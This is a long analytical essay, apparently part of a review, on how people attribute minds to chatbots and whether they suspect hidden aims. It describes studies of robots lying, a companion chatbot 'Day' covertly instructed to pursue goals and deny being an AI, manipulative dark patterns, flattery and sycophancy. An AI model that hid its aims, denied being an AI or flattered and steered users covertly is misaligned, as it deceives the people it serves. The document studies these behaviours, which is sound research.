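People's views of a chatbot's mind also change as they see more of the chatbot. In *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2026) ran four experiments with models including ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude. Some participants read short examples of a chatbot's answers, while others chatted with one. According to the team's Psychology Today article, *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026), people tended to attribute more of a mind to a chatbot after either experience. Even a brief demonstration raised ratings of agency, such as planning, but ratings of experience rose only in some cases.

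Reading examples sometimes had a larger effect than chatting. The team suggests that people who chatted mostly asked plain factual questions, as they would with a search engine, and so saw little of the humor and creativity found in the selected examples. The article does not mention assigning people to different kinds of conversation, so this explanation remains a guess.

Chen's second experiment fits the idea that what people see matters. Among participants who had watched the companion video or the tool video, those who used Theta before rating language models gave lower cognitive ratings than those who hadn't (5.41 versus 5.83 for the companion video, 4.79 versus 5.33 for the tool video). Half of Theta's answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves, which may have lowered the ratings. However, the evidence is weak because there was no reliable difference across all the groups together.

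In a longer study, *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people rated chatbots after several days of friendly conversation with one and after a period of journaling. They rated chatbots as slightly more alive after the conversations than after journaling, but not reliably more human-like.

Jacobs and colleagues found that people attributed more of a mind to chatbots if they had more prior exposure to them or generally tended to see human qualities in non-human things. The researchers didn't assign prior exposure, so people who already saw minds in chatbots may simply have used them more. Colombatto and Fleming's 2024 paper also linked greater use of ChatGPT with higher consciousness ratings, but the 2025 study found such a link only for social AI apps, not for chatbots in general. In the 2025 thesis *Artificial minds and real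 beliefs*, Jacobs also reports that loneliness predicts higher ratings of a language model's capacity to feel, depending on prior exposure, but not of its capacity to act.

Chen's team excluded people with more than basic knowledge of AI from the first experiment and people who used language models more than twice a week from the second. The videos may work differently on heavy users, who have already formed opinions from their own conversations.

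### A capacity to intend is not an explanation of a reply

Suppose Eva and Felix read the conversation in which a chatbot changes its answer about the capital of Australia from Canberra to Sydney. Eva rates language models at 6 out of 7 for "having intentions", but she thinks this reply came from training that made the chatbot give in to any objection. In her view, people also have intentions but don't do everything intentionally. Felix rates language models at 1 because he is sure no computer program intends anything. Yet when a friend asks him why the chatbot changed its answer, he says it wanted to please the user.

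Eva looks like the one who takes the intentional stance on Chen's questionnaire, but Felix does on a test where people explain the reply. Both are reasonable, because the questionnaire measures what people think language models are, while the test measures how they explain what one just did. Nobody has reported how closely the two measures agree for chatbots. The companion video may lead more people to answer the questionnaire as Eva does without leading anyone to explain a particular reply by a goal.

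Reliance is also a poor measure of whether people suspect a chatbot of having a hidden aim. One person may ignore ChatGPT's advice about the populations of Colombia and Germany because they think it is bad at geography. Another may suspect that ChatGPT steers shoppers toward certain brands but still accept its advice about populations, since it has nothing to gain from lying about them. None of these experiments gave the model or its maker anything to gain from a wrong answer, and none asked participants whether the model might be deceiving them.

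The machine video's one effect on reliance was to make people more wary of answers that contradicted themselves, which might not protect them from a chatbot with a hidden aim either. A chatbot that a firm has instructed to sell its services would usually give consistent advice, and the machine group agreed with 87% of Theta's consistent answers, half of which were wrong. To test whether people suspect a hidden aim, researchers could have Theta recommend one of two products, tell some participants that its maker sells that product, and ask everyone why they think it made the recommendation.

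Four preregistered experiments described by the Sentience Institute, a research organization, come somewhat closer to suspicion because they measured perceived threat. The 2,702 participants read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing the AI as sentient raised ratings of its mind more than describing it as autonomous did, but autonomy had the larger effect on perceived threat. Feeling threatened by an AI still isn't the same as suspecting it of concealment, because people can feel threatened by a machine that is completely open about what it is trying to do.

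## Whether people who see goals also expect deception

Consider again the company-registration chatbot that praises a weak business plan without mentioning its instruction to get visitors to sign up. A visitor who explains this praise by the chatbot's goals could come to suspect a hidden aim in four steps:

1. The chatbot has goals.
2. Its goals can differ from the ones it states. It says that it wants to help, but it may want sign-ups.
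3. It can keep track of what the visitor believes, such as that the praise is an honest opinion.
4. It could therefore conceal its aim, and it has a reason to do so if visitors who knew about the aim would ignore the praise.

None of these steps follows automatically from the one before. For example, people can see a chess computer as having the goal of winning without suspecting that it secretly wants to lose.

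### Where a user can stop

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), which covers 14 AI systems, reports that people generally attribute low to moderate mental agency to such systems, but more than they attribute to inanimate objects. Cicero, which Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, got the highest rating.

People who think a chatbot has goals may assume that those are the goals it states. Dennett's method encourages this assumption, because people using it infer what a thing ought to want from its purpose, and companies offer chatbots as helpful assistants.

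A user who believes a chatbot has helpful goals can still expect it to hide things. A doctor who wants a patient to stay calm has a reason to keep quiet about a bad prognosis. To feel safe from hidden aims, a user has to believe both that the chatbot wants to help and that it always helps openly.

A user may also think that the chatbot wants sign-ups but has no idea what the visitor believes. On this view, the chatbot never mentions its aim but isn't hiding it. Two experiments described earlier suggest that many people see machines this way. Only a minority explained the robot Pepper's behavior by saying it believed somebody was deceiving it, and readers rarely took an AI's mismatched compliments as politeness, which requires some idea of what the listener will like.

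Finally, a user could believe that the chatbot has another aim and knows what the visitor thinks, but is too clumsy to use this knowledge. As Datteri points out about the robot vacuum cleaner, people can ascribe a goal to a machine without expecting it to pursue the goal intelligently. Even a user who accepts all four steps has only concluded that the chatbot could conceal an aim, and may still not expect it to, just as most of us think any shop assistant could lie to us but still ask them which size to buy.

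### Expecting to be steered by a machine without a mind

A user who never thinks about the chatbot's mind can be just as suspicious of it as one who does. Such a user might reason that a company earns more if people keep talking to its chatbot, so it trains the chatbot on data about what keeps them talking. Training would then strengthen whatever works, such as flattery or a question at the end of every reply, and the chatbot would steer people toward longer conversations without telling them. This reasoning, which may or may not be true of any real chatbot, doesn't assume that the chatbot wants anything or knows what anyone believes.

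It is debatable whether this counts as deception. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI, sets a strict standard by requiring a deceiver to mislead someone with false information while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) is similarly strict, adopting Dennett's account of belief and arguing that something without beliefs can't really mislead. By this standard, only people who take the intentional stance toward a chatbot can expect it to deceive them.

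*Criticizing Danaher’s Approach to Superficial State Deception* quotes a much broader definition from the philosopher John Danaher, under which deception arises whenever someone or something uses signals to create a false or misleading impression. The definition doesn't mention beliefs or intentions, so a chatbot whose training has made it flatter people could easily qualify.

A user who expects to be steered but thinks that only minds can deceive will answer no to the question "Could this chatbot deceive you?" Questionnaire writers would do better to ask whether the chatbot might be steering people toward something without telling them, because users can agree with that whether they explain the chatbot by goals and beliefs or by mechanism.

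A little arithmetic shows why the two kinds of explanation are hard to compare. Let *g* be the probability, in a user's opinion, that a chatbot has goals. Let *c* be the probability that it steers people covertly if it has goals, and *m* the probability that it does so if it has none. Then:

expected covert steering = *gc* + (1 − *g*)*m*

Suppose that Greta and Hugo both think that a chatbot with goals has a 40% chance of having goals other than the stated ones. If it does, they give it a 50% chance of keeping track of what users believe, and if it does that too, a 50% chance of using this to conceal its aim. So for both of them:

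*c* = 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1

They disagree about chatbots without goals. Greta thinks that companies often train them to hold people's attention (*m* = 0.3). Hugo thinks of them as harmless writing tools (*m* = 0.02). Their expectations of covert steering are then:

| | Doubts that chatbots have goals (*g* = 0.2) | Believes that chatbots have goals (*g* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Greta | 26% | 12% |
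| Hugo | 4% | 9% |

If Hugo and Greta became convinced that chatbots have goals, Hugo would become more suspicious and Greta less so. Seeing goals raises a person's suspicion only if *c* is greater than *m*. Whether people who see goals are more suspicious than those who don't therefore depends partly on what the second group thinks of the machinery and the company that trained it.

### A robot receptionist that lies

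The best evidence that people will ascribe an intention to deceive to a machine comes from *Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021), a preregistered online experiment with 333 U.S. adults. In the story it used, Ken, a hotel receptionist, knows that the manager does paperwork in her office on Monday afternoons and doesn't want to be disturbed. When a guest asks to speak to her, Ken replies that she is not in the hotel.

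Each participant read one of four versions. Ken was either an experienced employee or an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. The manager either was in her office, as Ken thought, or had just gone out without Ken's knowledge, which made Ken's statement accidentally true. Participants then judged, yes or no, whether Ken had lied and whether Ken had intended to deceive the guest.

| | Human, false statement | Robot, false statement | Human, true statement | Robot, true statement |
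|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ken lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Ken intended to deceive | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |

Kneer shows the answers about intention only in a chart, but we can work them out from the published regression, which predicts "no" answers. For the robot's false statement:

odds of "no" = e^(−1.718) ≈ 0.18

share of "no" = 0.18 / 1.18 ≈ 15%

This leaves 85% who answered yes. Participants also blamed the robot about as much as the human.

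Kneer concludes that people apply the concept of lying to robots just as they do to humans. This is a fair summary for the false statement, though with roughly 95 people per version, the difference in perceived intention could be up to about 10 points in either direction. For the true statement, the 19-point gap is too large to attribute to chance. The true statement is arguably the better test of perceived intention, because only what Ken was trying to do can make it deceptive. However, the gap comes more from a rise for the human (from 83% to 97%) than from a fall for the robot (from 85% to 78%), and it isn't obvious why people should be surer that a human intends to deceive when the human happens to say something true.

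The experiment mainly tests the final step toward suspecting concealment, because the story supplies most of the others. In it, the robot "knows" the manager's habits and "thinks" that she is in her office. Participants had to accept these mental states to follow the plot, whatever they would have said about a real robot. They then judged whether a robot that says the opposite of what it thinks intends to deceive, and about four in five said that it does. So once people accept that a machine has beliefs, few seem to resist the idea that it intends to deceive. Most of the disagreement among chatbot users is probably about whether the chatbot has beliefs and aims of its own.

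The yes-or-no questions also kept participants from giving other explanations. A participant who thought the hotel had programmed the robot to protect the manager's time could say only whether the robot intended to deceive the guest. Some people may have said yes because they had no better way to say that the statement wasn't an accident.

It is unclear whether participants meant this literally. Kneer reports that in earlier work with Michael Stuart, people could say that an AI had "knowledge" in scare quotes instead of real knowledge, but most did not choose the scare quotes. That result may not extend to intentions, since people may find it easier to attribute knowledge to a machine.

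The setting also affects whether people see intentions in an AI. In another study Kneer co-wrote, people accepted that a painting by an AI was art, but would not say that the AI had wanted to make a painting or even believed that it was making one. People may be more ready to see an intention behind a lie than behind a painting. If so, the figure of about four in five can't be applied to ordinary conversations with chatbots, where no narrator tells the user that the chatbot has said the opposite of what it thinks.

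### A kind lie, a hidden camera and a sore back

Helpful aims and deception went together in an experiment by Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*. They gave 498 people one of three stories, each based on a type of robot deception that Danaher had distinguished:

- External state deception misrepresents the world outside the robot. Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's, asks her robot assistant when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago, but the robot tells her that he will be home soon.
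- Hidden state deception conceals something about the robot. A cleaning robot in a vacation rental records video while a guest is staying there, and the guest doesn't know.
- Superficial state deception suggests an inner state that the robot lacks. While carrying a couch with a co-worker, a robot without feelings remarks that it will be really sore tomorrow. The co-worker tells it to stop and gets somebody else to help.

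Participants said whether the robot's behavior was deceptive and rated how deceptive it was from 0 to 100. They also rated their approval from −100 to 100 and wrote how they would justify what the robot did.

| | Husband | Camera | Sore back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called it deceptive | 93 of 169 (55%) | 117 of 161 (73%) | 92 of 166 (55%) |
| Average deceptiveness rating | 62.4 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
| Average approval | 22.7 | −74.6 | −39.3 |
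| Cited programming or a robot's inability to deceive | 14 | 25 | 46 |

The story about Maria's husband shows that assuming a robot has helpful goals does little to protect people from deception. Ninety-eight of the 169 participants justified the lie as a way of sparing her feelings or preventing harm. Most participants called the robot deceptive, and on average they approved of what it did. But they were asked to justify the lie, which invites people to look for a good reason, so their answers don't show that they would have explained it by a kind intention unprompted.

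The camera case comes closest to a hidden aim, and it produced the highest ratings for deceptiveness and by far the strongest disapproval. But the robot conceals an ability to record rather than a goal, so someone who sees it as just a recording device can call its behavior deceptive without thinking it has an aim. More importantly, participants learned about the recording from the story, so they were judging a deception they already knew about. A user who suspects a chatbot of having a hidden aim has to think of that possibility unprompted.

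The answers about programming are the most relevant to the difference between mentalistic and mechanistic explanations, but Rosero and colleagues combined two different answers in one category. "It was programmed to say that" is a mechanistic explanation that allows for covert steering, while "Robots can't deceive" rules out any deception. Greta might give the first answer, and Hugo could give either.

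The story about the sore back drew more than three times as many answers about programming as the story about Maria's husband, but 55% of people called the robot deceptive in each. This suggests that thinking about programming doesn't make people see less deception. The evidence is weak, though, because the stories also differ in their setting, the people involved and the harm done, and each type of deception appeared in only one story.

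Comparing people who read the same story would be more informative. Rosero and colleagues don't report such a comparison, but someone could make it from their published data. Of the people who read the story about the sore back, 46 mentioned programming or an inability to deceive and 120 didn't. With groups of this size, a difference of about 17 percentage points in the share who called the robot deceptive would be statistically significant. But someone would first have to reread the 46 answers and separate the people who think the robot was programmed to mislead from those who think it can't deceive.

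### False answers from ChatGPT

A ChatGPT user who gets a false answer has no story to explain it. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 people in Britain and the United States about such answers and interviewed 12 of them in early 2024. They deliberately count a false or misleading answer as "deceptive" even if nothing intended to mislead anyone, because people tend to trust what a fluent chatbot tells them.

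All 220 respondents had said beforehand that they had received deceptive answers, so the survey can't show how common this experience is. Their most frequent complaints about these answers were oversimplification (54%) and outdated information (42%), neither of which suggests an ulterior motive. Afterward, 54% kept using ChatGPT, 39% used it less and 7% stopped.

In the interviews, half of the 12 participants had no idea why ChatGPT gives false answers. Zhan and colleagues describe the explanations of five others:

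- Three thought that its objective seemed to be to produce answers that sound right, whatever the question.
- One thought that it sometimes misinterprets words in the user's request.
- One suspected that the information it learned from was wrong.

The three who mentioned an objective attributed to ChatGPT a goal other than accuracy, which is what most users want from it. That is part of suspecting a hidden aim, but they didn't suggest that ChatGPT knows its answers are false or that it keeps anything from the user. They may not have taken the intentional stance at all, since "objective" can just as well refer to what developers train a model to do.

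None of the five explanations involves concealment, which shows that someone can describe a chatbot in terms of a goal, and have good reason to distrust its answers, without suspecting it of hiding anything. The sample is too small to show that such suspicion is rare. The chatbots of early 2024 also made more obvious mistakes than today's, which may have made incompetence seem the natural explanation.

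### Users' explanations of manipulative replies

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) seems to come closest to studying explanation and suspicion in the same people. The researchers interviewed 34 regular users of language models, aged 19 to 29 and mostly students or recent graduates, about manipulative design in chatbots. They call such design "dark patterns", a term for website designs that trick people into things like subscriptions. Their definition covers anything in a conversation that manipulates or deceives users, whether a company intended it or it emerged from training, and they explicitly do not ascribe intentions to the model.

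Each participant read 11 short scenarios, each with two possible chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. In one scenario, a user asks which color of light helps people fall asleep. Both replies recommend warm colors, but the manipulative one adds product recommendations with prices. In another, the user has stopped taking medication and describes it as a spiritual awakening, and the manipulative reply congratulates them. The interviewer asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

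Thirty-one of the 34 participants noticed the product recommendations, but only 17 noticed excessive flattery and 19 noticed needlessly long replies. Many regarded politeness and praise as normal for a chatbot. This is worrying because users may miss a hidden aim when a chatbot pursues it through flattery, for example by praising a weak business plan to get a sign-up.

It is unclear how often participants recognized the manipulation. Shi and colleagues report that they did so in 310 of 374 cases (83%), but also that the average participant recognized about 7.5 of the 11 patterns (68%). The interviewer explained the pattern to participants who had missed it, and the higher figure may include those who then agreed. This would fit the results for flattery, which 17 people noticed, although a later analysis includes 25. Even the lower figure probably overstates how often people notice manipulation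 in daily life, since the participants answered the same question about manipulation 11 times and always had a neutral reply for comparison.

Some participants explained the manipulative replies by saying that the system was trying to persuade them, while others insisted that it was only predicting text. A middle group said that it had no inner life but still described its replies as if it cared or felt disappointed. Shi and colleagues don't report how large these groups were or compare how many patterns each one noticed.

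They do suggest how explanation and suspicion might be connected. In their view, users who ascribe persuasive intentions to a model may lower their defenses and trust it as they would a person, while users who deny that it has a mind may resist its influence but miss subtle manipulation. It isn't clear why the first group would lower their defenses, because people usually become more careful when they notice a salesperson trying to persuade them. Trust seems more likely in users who ascribe kindness to a chatbot. The suggestion that people who see only text prediction miss subtle manipulation is more plausible, but they give no numbers for either suggestion.

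Participants combined explanation and suspicion in several ways. One described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way", accepting that it was manipulation but assuming it was harmless. Another said that a chatbot was echoing the user's view to keep them engaged. This could describe what the chatbot wants or what its training rewards, but it expresses suspicion either way. A third thought that a possibly biased suggestion was objective fact and did not allow for the possibility of manipulation. This is roughly Hugo's view, and it shows that treating a chatbot as a neutral machine can make people less watchful.

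In 57 of the 310 cases (18%), participants preferred the manipulative reply even though they recognized the manipulation, for instance because they enjoyed the praise or found the information convenient. A study that measures suspicion by whether people reject a reply would miss these participants.

The interviews could still provide a first test. Coders could sort the 34 participants by how they explained the replies, then compare how many patterns each group had noticed before the interviewer explained anything. With so few participants, a correlation would need to be about 0.34 or higher to be statistically significant, so the test would detect only a fairly strong link.

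### What polls measure

As of December 2026, no published study seems to measure both how people explain a chatbot's behavior and whether they expect it to deceive them or develop goals of its own. The idea that people who see goals in a chatbot's behavior are more likely to expect hidden ones is therefore still an inference.

Some researchers would predict the opposite. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, write that users who assume a chatbot has mental states are more likely to rely on it too much or become emotionally dependent on it. Their experiments can't settle the question because language models played the users. Both views could be right, since people who see a caring friend in a chatbot and people who see a scheming salesperson both attribute a mind to it. A single score for mind attribution wouldn't distinguish the two groups, so their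 opposite reactions could cancel out.

Polls have asked many more people about AI, but mostly about harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the same month, 33% said they were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming humanity, and 52% about humans using AI to do so. That question made people choose the greater concern, so many of the 52% may also worry about autonomous agents. These answers don't show whether people expect deception, because an AI system can do harm openly, or hide a minor aim such as selling someone a night light.

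In a poll of Epoch Times readers reported by California Insider, 76% agreed that advanced AI systems will develop objectives that humans did not explicitly specify, and 96% agreed that AI-generated responses can influence important decisions without users realizing it. If the same readers answered both questions, at least 20% (96 minus 76) accepted unnoticed influence without agreeing that AI will develop its own objectives. Like Greta, these readers may expect a machine without goals to steer people.

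This evidence is weak. Epoch Times readers are not a representative sample of any wider group, and influence that users don't notice may be accidental. The question about objectives concerned advanced future systems, while the one about influence could apply to any chatbot today. Nobody asked the readers to explain anything a chatbot had said.

A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could ask people to explain an ordinary chatbot reply before asking about hidden aims, because the reverse order might suggest goals to them. They should ask separately whether the chatbot has goals other than the stated ones, whether it keeps track of what users believe, and whether it might steer people without telling them. The answers would show which of these people believe, and whether those who give purely mechanistic explanations are as suspicious as those who mention goals. About 200 participants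 would give a good chance of detecting a correlation as weak as 0.2. A more realistic test would let people use a chatbot that has an undisclosed goal, as researchers have done in a month-long experiment.

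## A month with a chatbot that had an undisclosed goal

In the summer of 2025, 22 adults spent about a month chatting with Day, a companion chatbot that researchers had instructed to pursue particular goals in every conversation. They knew that Day was an AI, but nobody had told them about the goals. Yun, Taranova and Wang then interviewed each participant and revealed the goals at the end (*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, 2026).

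Day therefore had a hidden aim. Its users had only their conversations with it to judge by, whereas readers of the robot stories had a narrator to point out such an aim.

### Two strategies and one personality

Two language models ran Day. At the start of each session, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read everything the participant and Day had written so far and wrote a plan. The plan contained a psychological profile of the participant, advice on how to talk to them, shared memories to mention, and a few goals for the conversation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote Day's replies, with the plan in its instructions for every message.

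Each plan followed one of two strategies. Under the depth-seeking strategy, which the researchers call "vertical", Gemini looked for the person's motivations, fears and values, and set goals for exploring a few topics thoroughly. Under the breadth-seeking or "horizontal" strategy, it looked for gaps in Day's information about the person and set goals for filling them. For example, if a participant mentioned feeling guilty about a lazy afternoon, a depth-seeking Day might ask in the next session where the guilt came from, while a breadth-seeking Day might ask about music.

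Claude was given the same fixed instructions under both strategies. It had to play the user's best friend, never admit to being an AI, and claim to have a body that eats, sleeps and feels pain. It had to say when it was bored, and it could change the subject. If a user answered a question with just "good", it had to reply with something like "C'mon, that's it?" Yun and colleagues present boredom as part of the breadth-seeking strategy and persistence as part of the depth-seeking one, but the fixed instructions asked for some of both under either strategy.

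### Twenty-two people and a calendar

The researchers recruited through snowball sampling, starting with people they could reach and finding others through them. The participants came from 15 cultural backgrounds but were otherwise quite similar. Their average age was 24, and most were students or young professionals, several in technical fields.

Participants had to complete eight sessions of at least five minutes. On average they completed 8.8 sessions, sent about 168 messages over 26 days, and chatted for 3.4 hours, five times the required 40 minutes.

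The date determined which strategy Day used. It was depth-seeking until July 22, breadth-seeking until August 22, and then depth-seeking again, so what a participant experienced depended on when they chatted:

| Strategies experienced, in order | Participants |
|---|---|
| Depth only | 4 |
| Depth, breadth | 6 |
| Breadth, depth | 4 |
| Depth, breadth, depth | 8 |

Eighteen of the 22 participants began with the depth-seeking version of Day, and nobody used only the breadth-seeking version. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a strategy from that of getting to know Day. A participant annoyed by sudden changes of topic in August may have been reacting to the breadth-seeking strategy, to the contrast with July, or to a chatbot that was no longer new.

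The records also contain small inconsistencies. The paper mentions three changes of strategy but gives dates for only two. It lists eight people as having experienced both changes, but one of them chatted over a period of 29 days, and the changes were 31 days apart.

### A three-stage interview

The interviews took about 40 minutes. For the first 20, participants reread their own conversations with Day, highlighted anything surprising, confusing or typical, and explained why. The interviewer revealed nothing about how Day worked.

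Participants then spent ten minutes reading anonymous excerpts from other people's chats. In one, Day discussed whether anyone can change a rigged social system, and in another it asked about the weirdest food someone had tried recently. Reading the excerpts often led participants to form theories about Day and to question whether replies they had thought personal were part of a pattern.

Finally, the interviewer showed participants Day's plans for them. One student of Korean literature had told Day that she disliked her daily coffee and called it "liquid responsibility". Day's files listed this as a memory labeled "emotional resonance", and one of Day's goals was to explore the emotional and philosophical significance of her coffee ritual.

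The best feature of the design is that participants explained Day's behavior before they knew its goal. But the second stage gave them evidence that ordinary users never get. Yun and colleagues don't report how many people already sensed an intention when they had read only their own chats.

### Half of them sensed an agenda

Eleven of the 22 participants reported that Day sometimes felt as if it "had its own agenda", mainly because of the way it asked questions. The literature student felt "pushed" by one question after another and wanted time to relax. A business student said she was "just responding to Day, who had more control". A game developer was frustrated that the breadth-seeking Day changed the topic "every 5 answers". But four participants liked Day's initiative, and one of them thought it asked better follow-up questions than people do.

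Users who sensed an intention did not always complain about it. An engineering student said that when she vented to ChatGPT, it agreed with her and she continued to spiral. Day instead told her it was more curious about something else, which changed her train of thought. This is what she meant when she said Day had "a mind of its own", and she seems to have found it helpful.

The same persistence also led people to explain Day as a mechanism. Eight participants said Day felt fake when it kept returning to a topic, more like a script than a partner with intentions. Day did have a script, so a person who explained it mechanistically could get as close to the hidden instructions as one who sensed an agenda.

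The eleven had accepted part of the earlier argument from goals to concealment, that Day had goals, and perhaps also that it had goals other than being a friend. But in the published remarks about its agenda, no one accuses Day of keeping it secret.

One participant did become suspicious, but apparently because of a fault. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman who became friendly with Day while chatting in Italian. Then Day lost its memory and switched genders, and she felt that she had lost her "bestie". The researchers reconstructed a diary from her chats and interview, partly using Claude, and in it she tells Day that it is suspicious. All her chats took place during the first depth-seeking period, so a change of strategy can't explain what happened.

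Eleven participants deliberately tested Day, though they were not necessarily the same eleven who sensed an agenda. One told it "I love you" to see whether it had human traits, another checked its memory, and a third tried to catch it getting the year wrong. These were tests of what Day could do or whether it seemed human. To look for a hidden goal, a participant could have changed the subject several times and watched where Day steered the conversation.

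### How explanations changed after the reveal

Yun and colleagues report that the reveal fundamentally changed how all 22 participants saw Day. A man who worked in machine learning said, "I had no clue Day would have conversational goals". The literature student now thought that "Day was the mastermind of our conversation". But an accounting consultant said the information didn't matter at all, since nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to use one. Her view doesn't seem to have changed fundamentally, so the 22 probably include some people who reacted very mildly.

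The changes are clearer for particular behaviors. Sixteen participants had noticed Day adjusting to their feedback. After the reveal, 11 looked back on such moments more critically. One had believed that Day "learned I didn't want to go deeper", then realized that the breadth-seeking version never goes deeper. Three people laughed at themselves for changing their own behavior to try to influence Day. Still, 16 continued to credit Day with responding to them.

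These 16 were at least partly right. Gemini wrote a new plan from the whole chat history before every session, and Claude was instructed to match the user's language and notice when they lost interest. Anyone who concluded from the reveal that Day had merely followed a fixed pattern was overcorrecting.

Participants also kept using mentalistic language, saying that Day "wanted depth" or "decided to move on". The researchers call this pragmatic anthropomorphism, which means treating an AI as a social partner while knowing it is artificial. In their later paper, Yun and colleagues write that all the participants kept talking this way, but the original paper gives no count.

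This is weaker evidence than it seems that people still explain a chatbot's behavior by goals and beliefs once they understand the mechanism. The reveal explained little of the mechanism, since it showed participants a list of "conversation goals", and someone who has read that list can reasonably say that Day wanted depth. The short video about next-word probabilities, described earlier, came much closer to a mechanistic explanation. The word "wanted" also doesn't show that participants thought of Day as a person, since 13 of the 22 only ever called it "it".

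### Feeling empowered and feeling disenchanted

According to Yun and colleagues, the reveal empowered some participants and left others disenchanted, as if they had seen a puppet's strings. They don't count either group, but the closest figure for the empowered is the 12 participants who wanted controls of their own after the reveal, such as being able to tell Day to "stop digging so deep on days I'm tired". The literature student, who had felt dragged along at Day's pace, thought seeing its plan would help her organize the conversation.

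The empowered and the disenchanted users may partly be the same people. One man was pleased that Day's goals had kept it from being a "wet blanket", but would rather not have known how it worked, because he would keep looking for "hooks" in its replies. The game developer's diary, which the researchers also reconstructed with Claude's help, describes him as disappointed that Day never cared about him and eager to use Day's strategies on other people.

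The researchers recommend "translucent design", in which users can inspect a chatbot's strategy when they want to but don't see it all the time. This would suit the man who worried about hooks, but it would do less for users who don't suspect a strategy, because they have little reason to look.

### Sensing a mind and finding the instructions

Half the participants sensed that Day had an agenda, and it did have one, written by the researchers. But participants who felt that Day has "a mind of its own" were describing little of what the researchers had written. To detect the hidden strategy, a participant would have had to say something like "It is trying to learn about as many parts of my life as possible."

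The machine learning specialist guessed a purpose of the study and tried to help with it, but was still surprised to learn that Day had goals. He deliberately gave certain answers so that Day could capture his values. This was a good guess, because Yun, Su and Wang (2026) used the same chats in *AI and My Values* to study how well an AI can infer people's values, and 19 of their 20 participants also took part in the agenda study. Yun, Su and Wang write that Day's instructions didn't mention extracting values, although the depth-seeking prompt did ask Gemini to identify the person's values.

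Another participant felt she should tell Day more about herself because this was "a values type of research". Ordinary chatbot users don't start out knowing somebody is studying them, so they might be slower to sense a purpose.

The fixed instructions could also make Day seem to have a will of its own. When the man who worried about hooks tried to drop a topic, Day replied, "Come on, that's it? I'm invested now". This startled him because he didn't expect a tool to resist. The reply closely follows the example in the instructions that Day used under both strategies. So he had noticed something developers had put there, but it wasn't the depth-seeking or breadth-seeking strategy.

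Eighteen participants experienced at least one change of strategy, so the study could have tested whether people notice such changes. Yun and colleagues don't report how many participants noticed one before the reveal, but they say participants struggled to tell programmed changes from their own theories about Day, such as that it was having an off day.

Day's goal of learning about the user was also relatively easy to sense, because every question was a clue. A chatbot that slips a product into a useful answer gives fewer clues. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) suggests that many users may not recognize advertising in a chatbot's replies. It recommends looking for small disclosure labels and asking whether it makes sense for the chatbot to mention that particular brand. Both checks concern the content of a reply, so users can make them without any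 view on whether the chatbot has a mind.

### What a control group would add

Nobody chatted with a version of Day that had no undisclosed goal, so we don't know how many people would have sensed an agenda anyway. A simple measure of detection is:

detection = share who sense an agenda when there is a hidden goal − share who sense one when there isn't

The study estimates that 50% of people sense an agenda in a chatbot that has one. If 45% also sensed one in a chatbot without an agenda, their suspicion would be almost no evidence that an agenda existed. If 10% did, people would be fairly good at telling the difference. The share might well be high for a chatbot with Day's personality but no agenda, since Day presses people for longer answers and complains of boredom.

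Removing Gemini's plans would not be enough to create a proper control group, because Day's fixed instructions also include bringing up new topics to learn more about its friend. The researchers would have to remove that instruction too, or tell the control group about it.

The comparison would also need more people. Researchers would need about 58 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a share of 50% from one of 25%. A month-long study of that size is feasible. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversations for four weeks, although they studied outcomes such as loneliness, not hidden aims. Random assignment would also solve the calendar problem.

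The snowball sample is a further reason not to generalize from the 50%. Friends and acquaintances of the researchers, many of them highly educated, may be unusually curious about how a chatbot works, and people recruited through one another may have compared notes. Even with a random sample of 22, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 31% to 69%.

The interview and the coding both favored talk of intentions. After the reveal, interviewers asked whether Day now felt more or less "agentic", and the coders took words like "want" and "decide" as signs that a participant attributed agency to it. Two researchers settled every code through discussion and didn't measure how often they had agreed beforehand. As with other free explanations, we can't tell from the codes who meant "want" literally.

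Before revealing the hidden goal, a follow-up study could ask each participant to explain a few of Day's replies and then guess what it was trying to achieve. Coders who didn't know which strategy Day had used could score the guesses. This would show whether people who explain Day's replies by its goals identify the hidden goal more often than people who think it is following a script.

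## Whether goals or mechanism better predict language models

Half of Day's users sensed an agenda, but that is of limited use unless it helps people predict what a chatbot will do. Dennett's reason for taking the intentional stance was also to predict behavior. The study in which people predicted GPT-4's answers didn't compare people who reasoned about goals with people who reasoned about mechanism, so it doesn't show which works better.

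### Predicting a sycophantic chatbot

Sycophancy means agreeing with users regardless of the truth. Suppose that Ida is writing a school essay about Napoleon with the help of a sycophantic chatbot. She thinks he was unusually short, although he was about average height for a Frenchman of his time. Here are two explanations of the chatbot's sycophancy:

- Goal: The chatbot wants to please Ida and does whatever is likely to achieve that.
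- Mechanism: Training has made the chatbot likely to repeat any opinion that a user states.

| What Ida does | Prediction from the goal | Prediction from the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| She says that Napoleon was short, then changes her mind and says he was average | It agrees both times | It agrees both times |
| She says that he was short, but asks for criticism because her teacher deducts a point for every mistake | It corrects her | It agrees that he was short |
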